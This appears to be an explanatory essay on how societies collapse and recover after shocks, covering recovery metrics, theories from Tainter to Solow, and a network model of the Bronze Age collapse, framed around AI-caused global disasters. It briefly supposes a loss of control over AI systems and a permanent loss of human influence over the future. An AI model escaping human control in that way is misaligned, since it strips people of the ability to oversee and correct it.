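# How societies recover from sudden shocks, and what that implies for disasters caused by AI

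## What counts as a shock, a collapse and a recovery

Societies have fared very differently after wars, plagues, earthquakes, famines and failures of government. Some rebuilt within a generation. Others lost their cities or most of their people, and nothing comparable stood in the same place for centuries. Archaeologists, historians and economists have long studied how fragile complex societies are and which of their features have predicted recovery after large shocks. Researchers on global risk have more recently taken up the same questions, because some modern dangers, such as nuclear war, engineered disease and advanced artificial intelligence, could do severe damage on most continents at once.

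The size of a loss depends on whether society recovers as well as on how many people die. Suppose two disasters each kill a tenth of humanity. After the first, the survivors restore farming, government and trade within fifty years, and their grandchildren live much as they would have without the disaster. After the second, nobody ever restores these things, and every later generation is worse off. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat recoverability as a separate quantity in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how AI could lead to catastrophe. Recovery can depend on whether a catastrophe leaves knowledge and the ability to organise in place or removes them for good.

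### Shocks and collapses

A shock is a sudden event, such as an earthquake, that damages people, buildings, institutions or networks faster than a society can adjust. A gradual change, such as soil losing its fertility over three centuries, is not a shock, though it may leave a society less able to withstand one. *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023), a policy brief by the United Nations Secretary-General, covers a narrower category of events that severely disrupt life for a significant share of the world's people and then spread harm from one sector to others. Its two examples from this century are the COVID-19 pandemic and the cost-of-living crisis of 2022. The world's political and economic organisation survived both, despite the great harm they did.

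A collapse is larger and rarer than a shock, and scholars define it in different ways. *The risk of climate ruin* (Bettis and colleagues, 2017) compares two well-known definitions. One is from the American anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who wrote in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity means the number of specialised roles, levels of administration and links of exchange in a society. *Theories and Models* (Roman, 2023), a survey of explanations for collapse, lists the usual marks of complexity, including social ranks, specialised occupations, elites who direct economic and political life from a centre, and rules that govern behaviour. According to a longer extract from Tainter, posted on a blog as *Joseph Tainter on 'Collapse'* (2021), a society must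 have held its level of complexity, or have been moving toward it, for more than one or two generations, so an empire that fell apart twenty years after conquering its neighbours would not qualify.

In *Collapse* (2005), the geographer Jared Diamond defined a collapse as a drastic, long-lasting fall in a sizeable region's population, in its political, economic or social complexity, or in both. Bettis and colleagues call this definition similar to Tainter's, and in most cases the two pick out the same events, but they differ on the Black Death. The plague killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, and the population took about two centuries to return to its earlier size. Diamond's definition counts this as a collapse, but Tainter's does not, because kingdoms, courts, the Church and trading towns carried on.

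Neither definition explains why a collapse should be a bad thing. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo, in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, point out that the breakup of the colonial empires in the twentieth century counts as a collapse if the word means the flattening of a hierarchy, yet most people would celebrate it. They propose instead that a society collapses when it loses its collective capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its people. Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches (2023), in *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, add that a definition of collapse needs a quantity that declines and a threshold below which some basic function is lost. A fishery, for example, has collapsed when the stock is too small to support anyone's livelihood, but not when the catch merely dips. For a society, the loss must also affect the majority, be hard to reverse and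 be a loss of capacity, so a country has not collapsed if its government is incompetent but better leaders could replace it.

This definition comes closest to what people fear when they use the word. It is also the hardest to apply to the distant past, because archaeologists can date a city's last royal inscription far more easily than they can measure how many of its inhabitants went hungry.

The most workable definition for comparing cases is therefore close to Tainter's, with Diamond's added condition that the loss must last. A collapse is a rapid, large and lasting loss of political and economic organisation, often but not always with a loss of population. By this definition, the Black Death was an enormous shock but not a collapse. Bettis and colleagues note that historical civilisations tended to collapse over decades, not years, so "rapid" here includes processes far slower than a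 shock. Some archaeologists object to the word "collapse" altogether and prefer "transformation".

### Five things a shock can destroy

Shocks differ in what they take away. Five kinds of loss need separate accounts:

- **People**, through death, injury or flight.
- **Physical capital**: houses, roads, machines, power stations, livestock.
- **Institutions**: governments, courts, armies, banks, and the habit of obeying and trusting them.
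- **Networks of exchange**, which carry goods, money, energy and information between places.
- **Knowledge**, whether in books, on computers or in the heads and hands of skilled workers.

Shocks damage different parts of a society. A plague kills people but leaves infrastructure intact. A bombing raid may flatten a city while most of the country's engineers survive to rebuild it. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, its factories still stood, but the state, its planning system and many of the links between suppliers and customers were gone. The cost-of-living crisis of 2022 did its damage mainly through exchange, as problems with food, energy and finance each made the others worse. The United Nations brief puts the number of people affected at over a billion.

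*Barbarigenesis and the collapse of complex societies*, a study of Rome and its aftermath, quotes a similar list from the literature. In a collapse, social ranks, the division of labour, flows of goods and information, monumental building and literacy all typically decline, but population contracts only "in severe instances". Someone who looks only at population can therefore miss a collapse in which a society lost its administrators, traders and scribes.

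The five kinds of loss also interact, because a society uses what it still has to replace what it has lost. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a society may keep its equipment, experts and records and still be unable to bring them to where they are needed. They also describe how damage can reinforce itself. For example, if communications fail, emergency crews cannot coordinate, so repairs take longer and communications stay down. Such loops can stay bounded, and a good response can weaken them, so any estimate of their strength has to rest on evidence about the particular system.

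### Resistance and recovery

Resistance is how little a society loses when a shock hits. Recovery is the return of some stated quantity, such as population, output or government, to a stated level. Two societies can end a crisis in the same condition, one because it lost little and the other because it recovered. Resilience covers both resistance and recovery, although many authors use the word for recovery alone. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020), for example, uses it to mean humanity's ability to recover from a global catastrophe, and contrasts this with the UN's official definition, which also includes resisting and absorbing a hazard.

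Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, turned the distinction into numbers. They studied 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years, using the quantity of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough index of how many people were active there. For each downturn they took three values: the level at the start (b), the lowest point (x) and the level at the end (e). Their two measures are:

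Resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

Recovery (which they call "resilience") = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

Resistance is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if everything is. Recovery is 1 for a full return to the starting level and 0 if the population stays at its lowest point. A population that falls from 100 to 60 and climbs back to 90 scores 0.43 for resistance and 0.6 for recovery. One that falls from 100 to 90 and stays there scores 0.82 for resistance and 0 for recovery. Both end at 90, so the final figure alone doesn't show which population withstood the shock better and which recovered better.

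Any claim that a society "recovered" is incomplete without answers to three questions: recovery of what, to what level, and for whom?

A society need not recover from all five kinds of loss together. Its population can regrow under a much simpler government, and a state can continue to exist without its land. In September 2023 Tuvalu, a Pacific island country, amended its constitution to declare that it would continue to exist even if it lost its territory to climate change. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo use this case to argue that losing territory need not be a collapse, provided that other countries take in the people and continue to recognise the state.

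The number of recoveries depends on the level that counts as recovered. In the data of Riris and colleagues, 133 of the 154 downturns (86%) ended before the population index had returned to its starting level. But about 40% of all the downturns ended with the index at 90% or more of that level, so lowering the threshold from 100% to 90% roughly triples the number of recoveries. New downturns also cut many recoveries short.

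Recovery can be measured against the starting level or against the path the society would have followed without the shock. Suppose an economy growing at 2% a year loses a fifth of its output and then resumes growing at 2%. It returns to its old level after about eleven years, and some will call that a full recovery. But it stays a fifth below the path it was on before the shock for as long as growth continues at 2%. Riris and colleagues met the same problem in their archaeological data. In the Caribbean, Korea and the Central China Plains, some populations were larger at the end of a "downturn" than at the start, because the researchers defined downturns relative to expected growth.

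Whether a society has recovered depends on which of its people are considered, because averages hide the differences between them. The United Nations brief reports that global shocks hit the poorest hardest and leave them more exposed to the next shock, and that more women than men lost their jobs during the COVID-19 pandemic. National output can return to its old level while these people are still worse off. A city can regain its old population through migration even though most of the families who lived there before the disaster have died or left. Conversely, the end of an empire may be a relief to its subjects even if it is a disaster for its court.

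### AI disasters and permanent losses

Governments have only begun to define disasters in which AI plays a part. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harms such as injury or the disruption of critical infrastructure (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) adds a draft definition of an "AI disaster". According to a summary by techUK, a British trade body, this is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources, so a disaster could be limited to a single town. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident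 response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident becomes a matter for the whole world, and proposed some.

A large AI disaster short of extinction is much bigger than the OECD's minimum. It kills or impoverishes many people on most continents but leaves the survivors in control of their own future. The kinds that matter are an engineered pandemic, an attack on infrastructure, a sudden failure or shutdown of AI services, a war, and a loss of control over AI that people reverse after severe damage.

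Some outcomes, called existential catastrophes, can never be reversed. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, names three: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia from which there is no escape. Sienicki and Sienicki use a similar list, but their third item is the permanent loss of human influence over the future. An existential catastrophe may follow a disaster or happen without one, for instance if people gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take any of them back.

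The relation between the two is a matter of simple probability. Let C be a global catastrophe within some period, and E an existential outcome. Then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C)

The last term is the probability that E happens and C does not. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of a global catastrophe, that 20% of such catastrophes end in a permanent loss, and that there is a 3% chance of a permanent loss without any catastrophe. The total is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.03, or 5%. The table shows how the total changes with the inputs.

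| Case | P(C) | P(E given C) | P(E without C) | P(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 20% | 3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe half as likely | 5% | 20% | 3% | 4% |
| Permanent loss after a catastrophe half as likely | 10% | 10% | 3% | 4% |
| Both halved | 5% | 10% | 3% | 3.5% |
| Only the milder catastrophes prevented | 5% | 30% | 3% | 4.5% |

Preventing half of all catastrophes lowers the risk of a catastrophe without recovery by the same amount as halving the share from which people never recover. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to extinction. They multiply the probabilities that a catastrophe starts, that it becomes global, and that it then kills everyone. Halving any one of the three halves the product, so they advise asking which factor people can halve the most times with a given budget. Equal cuts in percentage points, however, can have different effects.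 In the starting case, where P(C) is 10% and P(E given C) is 20%, taking five points off P(C) lowers the total by one point, while taking five points off P(E given C) lowers it by half a point. Better recovery also does not reduce the 3%.

The last row of the table is a numerical example of a warning from Sienicki and Sienicki. In this example, half of the possible catastrophes are mild, with a 10% chance of permanent loss, and half are severe, with a 30% chance. A measure that prevents all of the mild ones cuts P(C) in half. It also raises P(E given C) from 20% to 30%, because only the severe ones remain, so the total falls to 4.5% instead of 4%. The prospects for recovery look worse, although the world is safer.

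These figures are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, not estimates. The formula holds whatever values go into it, and Sienicki and Sienicki call it an accounting identity. Real values would depend on how many deaths or how much ruin count as a catastrophe, and over what period. Nobody can obtain them by counting past cases, because no disaster in recorded history has caused an existential outcome. Historical evidence about how societies fared after smaller shocks bears mainly on P(E given C). That evidence can't show that a loss is permanent, because a society that has not recovered after a hundred years may still do so. Calling a loss permanent therefore requires a reason why the survivors could never rebuild.

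## Theories of why societies collapse and what lets them recover

A theory of collapse has to explain why a society could survive a shock in one century and not in another, which a list of the disasters before the collapse does not do. The Minoans of Crete had lived through earlier earthquakes, and Rome had fought off invaders from the north for centuries. Roman objects to every explanation that rests on a single invasion, drought or eruption, because the society had usually survived the same kind of event before. The theory also matters for recovery, since whatever made the society fragile may still be there when the survivors start to rebuild.

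### The rising cost of complexity

Joseph Tainter's theory starts from the fact that people add complexity to solve problems. A kingdom that suffers raids raises an army, taxes people to pay the soldiers, and then needs collectors and records to gather the taxes. Each addition helps, but the kingdom has to maintain it long after the raids stop. People also try the solutions that take the fewest resources first, so later ones take more for each unit of benefit. Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, calls this pattern diminishing returns to complexity. Past some point an extra layer of government uses more resources than it brings in, leaving the society with nothing to spare for the next shock.

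Much of Joseph Tainter's evidence for falling returns comes from modern institutions. A Soviet study of 1924 found that the first two years of schooling raised a worker's skills by 14.5% a year, the third by 8%, and the next three by 4–5% a year. In the United States, life expectancy divided by the share of national income spent on health fell by nearly 60% between 1930 and 1982. The health figure is weak evidence because lifespans cannot rise in proportion to budgets, so the ratio would fall even if doctors spent every extra dollar well. Nobody has a comparable measure for the benefits of a whole government.

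Tainter's evidence about whole societies comes from history. Conquest was profitable for Rome at first, because each new province came with accumulated treasure. Afterwards Rome had to use yearly harvests to pay for governing and defending the provinces. In 64 CE the emperor Nero, short of money, cut the main coin's silver content from 98% to 93%, and his successors kept cutting it until the coin was worthless. Between 235 and 284 the empire had 26 legitimate emperors and perhaps 50 usurpers. It survived by doubling the army and enlarging the government, but the taxes to pay for them were so heavy that peasants abandoned their land. In 476 unpaid, mostly Germanic troops overthrew the last emperor in Italy.

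Byzantium, the eastern half of the empire, responded to an equally serious crisis in the opposite way. Plague killed between a quarter and a third of the population in the sixth century, and Arab armies took Syria, Palestine and Egypt, the richest provinces, in the seventh. Around 659 the government halved soldiers' pay for the second time in about forty years. It then gave them land in return for hereditary military service and merged civil administration into the army. Cities shrank to fortified hilltops, and schooling seldom went beyond basic reading and arithmetic. But the army now fed itself, and after 840 the empire nearly doubled in size.

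In Tainter's third outcome, a society keeps growing more complex by finding new resources, as modern Europe did with the produce of colonies, then with coal, oil and nuclear fuel. He attributes this partly to luck. On his theory, then, a society recovers if it reduces what its institutions consume or finds new energy to sustain them, and it fails if it tries to restore all of them with fewer resources. Tainter (2014) adds in *Complexity, problem-solving, sustainability and resilience* that a resilient society needs problem-solving capacity in reserve.

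The argument's weakness is that historians usually treat the state's collapse as the evidence that returns had fallen too far. Constantinople, the Byzantine capital, survived two long Arab sieges after the reforms began. If either siege had succeeded, historians would now see the same reforms as symptoms of decay.

### How one failure becomes many

Tainter's theory explains why a society has no reserves. Theories of systemic risk explain how damage in one place reaches the rest. It can do so in three ways:

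- **Contagion**: a failure passes along links, as when one bank's default ruins the banks that lent to it.
- **Loss of a key node**: a hub fails on which many others depend, such as a major airport or a central part of a power grid.
- **Synchronous failure**: several crises strike at once and make each other worse.

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) models mathematically how contagion depends on the pattern of links between banks. Banks in the model borrow from one another, invest the money, and must repay before the investments mature. Each also has debts to outsiders, such as depositors, which it must pay first. If a bank's early returns fall short, it sells its investment at a loss. If that doesn't raise enough, it defaults, and the banks that lent to it lose money and may default too.

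When shocks are small, a network of banks is safest if every bank has lent equally to every other, and most fragile if the banks form a ring in which each owes everything to a single lender. When shocks are large, dense links spread the damage, and banks do much better in separate groups that owe each other little.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose that each of ten banks can absorb a loss of 10, and that one of them loses 55. It absorbs 10 and passes on 45. In the fully linked network, the other nine lose 5 each and survive. In the ring, the next bank absorbs 10 and passes on 35, and five banks fail before the sixth absorbs the rest. Now suppose the first loss is 120, more than the 100 that all ten could absorb together. In the fully linked network, all ten fail. If the banks form two separate groups of five, one group fails and the other loses nothing, but depositors and other outsiders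 bear a loss of 70 instead of 20.

This result is about debts, and other links can behave differently. In earlier work on industries that supply one another, Acemoglu and colleagues found that the risk of a large downturn depended on how unequal the links were, not how dense. So the result may not hold for trade between kingdoms, although researchers have applied the same ideas to the Bronze Age states of the eastern Mediterranean. The model also doesn't directly cover recovery, because it ends when the banks have settled their debts.

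Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues address recovery in *Synchronous failure* (2015). They argue that stresses build up slowly inside separate systems until they exceed what each can cope with, and that the resulting crises then combine and spread through tightly linked networks.

Their main example is the 2008 financial crisis. Oil rose from $90 to nearly $150 a barrel between January and June. When American petrol passed $4 a gallon, many households in distant suburbs could no longer afford their homes. They defaulted on mortgages that backed securities held by banks around the world, and global trade collapsed. Homer-Dixon and colleagues concede that researchers disagree about what triggered the crisis.

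They predict that recovery will become harder as the world grows more connected. After most past disasters, undamaged regions could send money, goods and expertise. A crisis that hits nearly every region leaves few able to help. They acknowledge that connections also speed up repair when the damage is local. In 2008, central banks used those connections to halt the crisis. Their claim that such widespread crises are becoming more common rests on two cases from 2008, chosen to illustrate the framework, and not on a count of crises over time.

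### Cycles of growth and release

The ecologists C. S. Holling and Lance Gunderson reached a similar view of recovery by studying ecosystems. Their "adaptive cycle" has four phases, which a forest illustrates well. After a fire, fast-growing plants spread over open ground (growth). Trees then take over and lock up more and more of the nutrients in wood, so the forest becomes dense, uniform and full of fuel (conservation). A fire or a plague of insects frees those nutrients (release). Seeds, surviving plants and newcomers then determine what grows next (reorganisation). Applied to a society, the conservation phase is when institutions are efficient and tightly connected, with little slack.

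Cycles of this kind run at several scales at once. A burnt patch regrows quickly because the surrounding forest supplies seed, which it cannot do if the whole forest has burned. By the same reasoning, a ruined city recovers if its state is intact, and a ruined state recovers if its neighbours are intact. In this theory, a society can also recover in a new form, because the release phase frees people and resources for other uses.

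Cumming and Peterson argue in *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse* that the adaptive cycle describes collapse but gives little insight into its causes. This makes the theory hard to test. It does not specify how long each phase should last or how to measure a society's connectedness, so a historian can fit the phases to almost any rise and fall after the fact. Even an empire that stays rigid for five centuries does not refute the theory, because its release phase may still come later.

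Like Steel and colleagues, Cumming and Peterson want a definition of collapse with a measurable threshold. They propose that a social collapse should typically take less than 25 years and that its effects should outlast a generation. They reviewed 17 cases and identified 14 different mechanisms, which counts against any theory that offers a single cause.

### Hardship, elites and debt

Structural-demographic theory is easier to test because its causes can be counted. The American sociologist Jack Goldstone developed it to explain revolutions, and Peter Turchin, a scientist who builds mathematical models of history, extended it. It begins with a population that grows faster than its economy. Wages fall and rents rise, so ordinary people suffer while landowners prosper. More families can then afford to compete for high office, but the number of offices hardly changes, and some of the losers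 turn against the government. Meanwhile, the state goes into debt because it has more people to govern and more soldiers to pay, and the rich resist taxes.

Turchin combines the three pressures by multiplying them:

Political stress = popular hardship × competition among elites × state financial distress

Stress rises to about 3.4 if all three pressures rise from their normal level of 1 to 1.5, but only to 1.5 if hardship alone rises that much. A government that can pay its army and keep its elites united may therefore survive decades of riots by the poor.

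Recovery requires all three pressures to ease, and they ease at different speeds. A plague can raise wages within a few years by making workers scarce. The surplus of would-be leaders may last for a generation or more, until war, exile or poverty reduces their number, so political order can return long after living standards do. A crisis need not end in collapse. *State crisis theory* (Hartley 2023) compares five research traditions and distinguishes four outcomes: peaceful reform, elites who entrench themselves, violent breakdown, and collapse with extensive loss of population or of the state itself.

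Luke Kemp, a researcher on global risk at the University of Cambridge, gives inequality a larger role in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He argues that inequality takes hold where rulers can seize resources and have institutions for coercing people. The wealthy then buy power, which brings them more wealth. He said on the podcast *The Great Simplification* (2025) that settlements often start out equal and become unstable once inequality is high. Elites who profit from the inequality also block reforms that might save the society, according to *Cursed by inequality*, the Fairness Foundation's summary of one of his talks.

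Kemp's theory predicts that sharing wealth and political power more widely should help a society withstand shocks and recover from them. He also argues that commoners often gained when unequal states fell, so an account of recovery has to specify whose recovery it means. The summary of his talk attributes every major collapse to rising inequality, which is a very strong claim. Roman objects to theories of class conflict because nearly every state has had greedy elites and poor subjects for most of its existence, and the same objection applies here. To meet it, Kemp has to show that collapse becomes more likely as inequality rises, which requires data on unequal states that survived as well as those that fell.

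### Rebuilding capital after a disaster

The theories so far explain why recovery might fail, but economists have more often had to explain why it is so fast. In an article for the online economics library Econlib, the economist Jack Hirshleifer quotes John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century remark that a country laid waste by an enemy is, within a few years, much as it was before.

Robert Solow's growth model of 1956 offers a reason. Output (Y) depends on capital (K), the number of workers (L) and the level of technology and skill (A):

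Y = K^(1/3) × (A × L)^(2/3)

The exponent of one third is capital's usual share of national income. Suppose a war destroys half the capital and kills nobody. Output falls by about 21%, to 0.5^(1/3) of its old level. The loss is far less than half because more people now work with each remaining machine and produce more by running it for longer hours.

The same fact drives the recovery. In this example, the population grows by 1% a year, technology improves by 2%, 5% of capital wears out, and people save a constant share of income. Before the war, investment equals 8% of the capital stock each year, just enough to replace worn-out capital and keep pace with population and technology. After the war, investment is 21% smaller but the capital stock is 50% smaller, so investment equals 12.7% of it. Capital therefore grows at 7.7% a year instead of 3%.

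When the economy is near its old path, it closes the gap by (1 − 1/3) × (1% + 2% + 5%), or about 5.3%, a year, so half the gap disappears in 13 years. Output passes its pre-war level after five or six years, when it is still about 15% below the path it would have followed without the war. After 26 years it is about 5% below that path.

If a plague kills half the people and leaves the capital intact, total output falls by about 37%, but output per person rises by about 26%, because each survivor has twice as much capital to work with. This gain then fades because the survivors do not save enough to maintain that much capital per person. Unless the population regrows, total output gradually falls towards half of what it would have been without the plague.

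The model leaves out much of what the other theories cover, including government. It treats all capital as interchangeable, although a factory with intact machines and no electricity produces nothing. If output needs two inputs in fixed proportions, halving one of them cuts output by 50%, not the 21% the model gives. It also treats workers as interchangeable, so it cannot represent the effect of a plague that kills the few people who can run a power station. If a disaster lowers A by a fifth, output falls by 14% at once and ends up 20% below its old path. Investment cannot close that gap, because nothing in the model restores lost knowledge.

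In an article for Econlib, Hirshleifer distinguishes disasters that strike one community, where the wider society can help, from those that threaten the wider society itself. In the larger kind, the weak point is the exchange of food for manufactured goods. A government under strain fixes a low price for food, so farmers send less to the cities. People leave the cities, and factories make fewer of the goods that farmers want. The government may then seize crops, which gives farmers a reason to grow less.

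Russia went through this under the Bolsheviks' "war communism" of 1917–1921. Industrial production fell to 20% of its pre-war level, and Moscow and Petrograd lost more than half their people by 1920. The economy kept shrinking even after the Bolsheviks had won the civil war. It recovered substantially once they allowed money and private trade again in 1921, though peace also helped.

The Fraser Institute's *Can Economies Recover Quickly from Disaster?* (2023) opens with a 1987 passage in which Hirshleifer wrote that history suggests "an extraordinary resiliency of human populations and social structures". He added that nobody can prove that social breakdown will never follow a disaster, especially a nuclear war.

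### Where the theories disagree

Hartley found no outright contradictions among the five traditions once crises of worsening scarcity are separated from crises in societies that have enough. The theories above still lead to conflicting expectations about recovery. Mass death makes survivors richer in Solow's model and eases competition for land and work in Turchin's theory, but in Tainter's history it deprives the state of taxpayers. Hirshleifer treats flight from cities as a symptom of breakdown, but Byzantium grew stronger after its cities shrank. Part of this conflict is about what counts as recovery, since the Byzantine state and army grew stronger while city life and schooling were much reduced.

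| Theory | What should help recovery | What should hinder it |
|---|---|---|
| Rising cost of complexity | Reserves, simpler government, new sources of energy | Restoring every old institution on a smaller income |
| Systemic risk | Undamaged outsiders, parts that can work alone | Dense links, dependence on a few hubs, several crises at once |
| Adaptive cycle | A larger intact system nearby, freedom to reorganise | Crises at several scales together |
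| Structural-demographic theory | Better wages, fewer rivals for office, sound state finances | A lasting surplus of would-be leaders, state debt |
| Inequality and extraction | Widely shared wealth and political power | Elites who block reform |
| Solow's growth model | Surviving workers and skills, steady saving | Loss of technology or skill, low saving |

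## Archaeological case: the eastern Mediterranean after 1200 BCE

In the thirteenth century BCE, several large states and dozens of small ones shared the eastern Mediterranean and the Near East. Egypt's pharaohs ruled the Nile valley and dominated Canaan, the coastlands to the north-east. The Hittites ruled much of Anatolia (now Turkey) and northern Syria from their capital, Hattusa. Assyria and Babylonia divided Mesopotamia (now Iraq). In Greece, the kings of what archaeologists call the Mycenaean culture governed small territories from palaces such as Mycenae, Pylos and Tiryns. Cyprus mined copper, and merchants from across the region traded at Ugarit, a port on the Syrian coast.

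These states depended on one another. Bronze was about nine parts copper to one part tin. The copper came from Cyprus and the tin from Anatolia or Central Asia. Kings also exchanged gifts, troops and brides. *Are civilizations destined to collapse?* (Linkov, Galaitsi and colleagues, 2024) reports at least 175 known exchanges among 28 polities before the collapse. Trade in food also let cities grow larger than the surrounding fields could support (Galaitsi, Trump and colleagues, 2025, *Navigating the precipice*). According to the history blog ACOUP (*Collections*, 2026), historians sometimes informally call this system a "concert of powers", after the balance of power in nineteenth-century Europe. The system had already survived a huge volcanic eruption on Santorini and a war between Egypt and the Hittites.

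Within about a century of 1200 BCE, the Hittite Empire ended, attackers destroyed Ugarit, and the Mycenaean palaces in Greece were burned or abandoned. Egypt survived but lost its hold on Canaan. Long-distance trade shrank and fewer people could write. The Hittite Empire, the Mycenaean palaces and the trading system as a whole therefore meet the definition of a collapse, but Egypt, Assyria and Babylonia do not. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from palaces, archives and towns. Archaeologists know much less about the farmers who made up most of the population, some of whom may have noticed little change except in the weather.

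### Drought, famine, earthquakes and raiders

For a long time, the evidence for drought was poorly dated. Several teams had linked the collapse to dry conditions detected in pollen from lake mud. In *Crisis in Context*, Knapp and Manning (2016) recalculated some of the dates and found the link much less certain than it had seemed. For instance, a study of mud from the Sea of Galilee had put a severe dry phase between about 1250 and 1100 BCE, but it relied on six radiocarbon dates, none from the layers in question. After allowing for uneven mud buildup, Knapp and Manning could place the dry phase only somewhere between 1665 and 765 BCE. They knew of no climate record from the region that could consistently date a change to within about ten years.

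Sturt Manning and other co-authors later found one that could, in the rings of about 18 juniper trees from Gordion, an ancient site some 230 km west of Hattusa (Manning, Kocik and colleagues 2023, *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc*). Junipers in the region grow narrower rings when spring and summer are dry. At the nearest modern weather station, 6.25% of years had less than 250 mm of rain, roughly the minimum for growing cereals, so the team took the narrowest 6.25% of rings as a sign of probable crop failure.

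Three such years came in a row from 1198 to 1196 BCE, give or take three years. Farming communities in the region usually stored enough to survive one bad harvest, but three would have exhausted the stores, and Hattusa was too far inland to bring in much grain by cart. Trees short of water close the pores in their leaves, which raises the share of carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon, in their wood. In four of the Gordion trees, this second test also pointed to dry conditions, from about 1232 to 1192 BCE.

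This is the best-dated evidence for any of the proposed causes, but it covers only central Anatolia and cannot explain the collapse alone. The same rings show an equally severe run of three years around 1494–1492 BCE, and the Hittite kingdom lasted nearly three centuries after that. Something else must have been different by 1198. One possibility is that branches of the royal family were fighting over the throne. Manning and colleagues accept that they cannot establish direct causation.

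Climate modelling helps to explain why the region was so dry. Katherine Power and Qiong Zhang simulated 8,000 years of climate in a study published in *Science Advances* in July 2026. According to Stockholm University's *Unravelling the climate behind the collapse of Bronze Age civilizations*, slow changes in the Earth's orbit dried the region over thousands of years, and natural cycles in the Atlantic added wet and dry spells. The worst droughts came when several of these processes coincided. The result depends partly on the choice of model. Power and Zhang's earlier *Climate variability and the Late Bronze Age collapse in the Peloponnese* (2025) found long droughts in two simulations but a stable climate in a third. They preferred the two that matched a cave record from southern Greece. Climate models also cannot explain what people did. "We don't know necessarily why those people moved,"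 Power said in Quinlan's *What 'The Odyssey' can teach us about climate chaos* (2026).

Letters from the period provide more direct evidence of hunger. The Hittite queen Puduhepa told Ramesses II of Egypt that she had no grain in her lands. His successor, Merneptah, claimed to have sent grain "to keep alive the land of Hatti", meaning the Hittites. A Hittite king scolded the king of Ugarit for not providing a ship to carry grain, calling it a matter of life or death. Knapp and Manning show that many of these letters have no secure date. Puduhepa's letter must predate the drought of 1198 BCE by more than a decade, since Ramesses II died in 1224 or 1213 BCE, depending on the chronology. The archaeologist Cyprian Broodbank reads the letters as a sign of strength, because they are the first records of states shipping grain in bulk over long distances by sea. If the Hittites lived with shortages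 for decades, they had come to depend on other people's ships. Manning and colleagues suggest that Ugarit, which had troubles of its own, may have held grain back.

The evidence for earthquakes is weaker. Scholars have listed 47 sites in the region that suffered destruction between about 1225 and 1175 BCE, and Amos Nur and Eric Cline proposed in 2000 that a series of earthquakes had struck many of them. But archaeologists find it hard to tell earthquake damage from the damage left by an attack or the collapse of a badly built wall. People moved back into many of these sites afterwards. Earthquakes have seldom ended whole societies, and Nur and Cline did not claim that these earthquakes had.

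Egyptian inscriptions attribute the destruction to raiders whom modern historians call the Sea Peoples. On the walls of his temple at Medinet Habu, Ramesses III listed the lands they had devastated before he defeated them in either 1188 or 1177 BCE. The list is unreliable. It includes Carchemish, a Hittite stronghold in northern Syria that survived under a branch of the royal family, and the Hittite homeland, although excavators now think the court left the capital, Hattusa, before anyone burned it.

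Letters from Ugarit are better evidence. In one, its king reported that seven enemy ships had come and burned his towns while his army was in Hittite country and his fleet was off another coast. Nobody can tie the letter to Ugarit's last days. Excavators once believed that the tablet was still in the kiln when the city fell, but later work showed that the "kiln" was an oven that squatters had built in the ruins. The letter does show that an alliance could weaken a city as well as protect it, since Ugarit's forces were away serving the Hittites.

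Unidentified attackers eventually destroyed Ugarit. At Hazor, in Canaan, only the elite quarters burned, which could mean a revolt. There is good evidence for drought in central Anatolia and for an attack on Ugarit, but no single cause fits every site. The causes could also have made each other worse, as in a synchronous failure. Hungry people migrate or turn to piracy, pirates cut trade routes, and palaces that lose trade have less to spend on soldiers and grain.

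### A model of the network

Linkov and colleagues, including Eric Cline, built a model to test whether the loss of one or two states could have brought down the rest. Its ten nodes are the city of Ugarit and nine regions: Assyria, Babylonia, Canaan, Crete, Cyprus, Egypt, mainland Greece, the Hittites and western Anatolia. Political links represent treaties and friendly relations, and commercial links represent trade. The team scored each link's strength from 1 to 4 and kept only those that scored 3 or 4, which left 21 political and 27 commercial links out of a possible 45 of each type.

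Three rules decide whether a node stands or falls:

1. It needs political links to at least two nodes that are still standing.
2. It needs to keep at least a third of its original commercial links.
3. If it fails in one layer, it fails in the other.

The researchers remove one or more nodes, then remove every node that now breaks a rule, and repeat until nothing more falls. They tried every combination of up to four starting losses. The results for one and two were:

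| Nodes removed at the start | Number of cases | Further nodes lost |
|---|---|---|
| One | 8 of 10 | None |
| One | 2 of 10 | One |
| Two | 27 of 45 | None |
| Two | 15 of 45 | One or two |
| Two | 3 of 45 | Five or more of the remaining eight |

The three severe cases are Egypt with Ugarit, Egypt with the Hittites, and the Hittites with Ugarit. In the last two, the whole network collapses.

The study focuses on the loss of the Hittites and Ugarit because both actually fell at around the same time. In the model, this leaves western Anatolia, Cyprus and Canaan with too few political links, so they fall next. Mainland Greece and Crete then lose too much trade and fall too. Egypt is left with two of its eight trading partners, less than a third, so it also falls. Assyria and Babylonia fall last.

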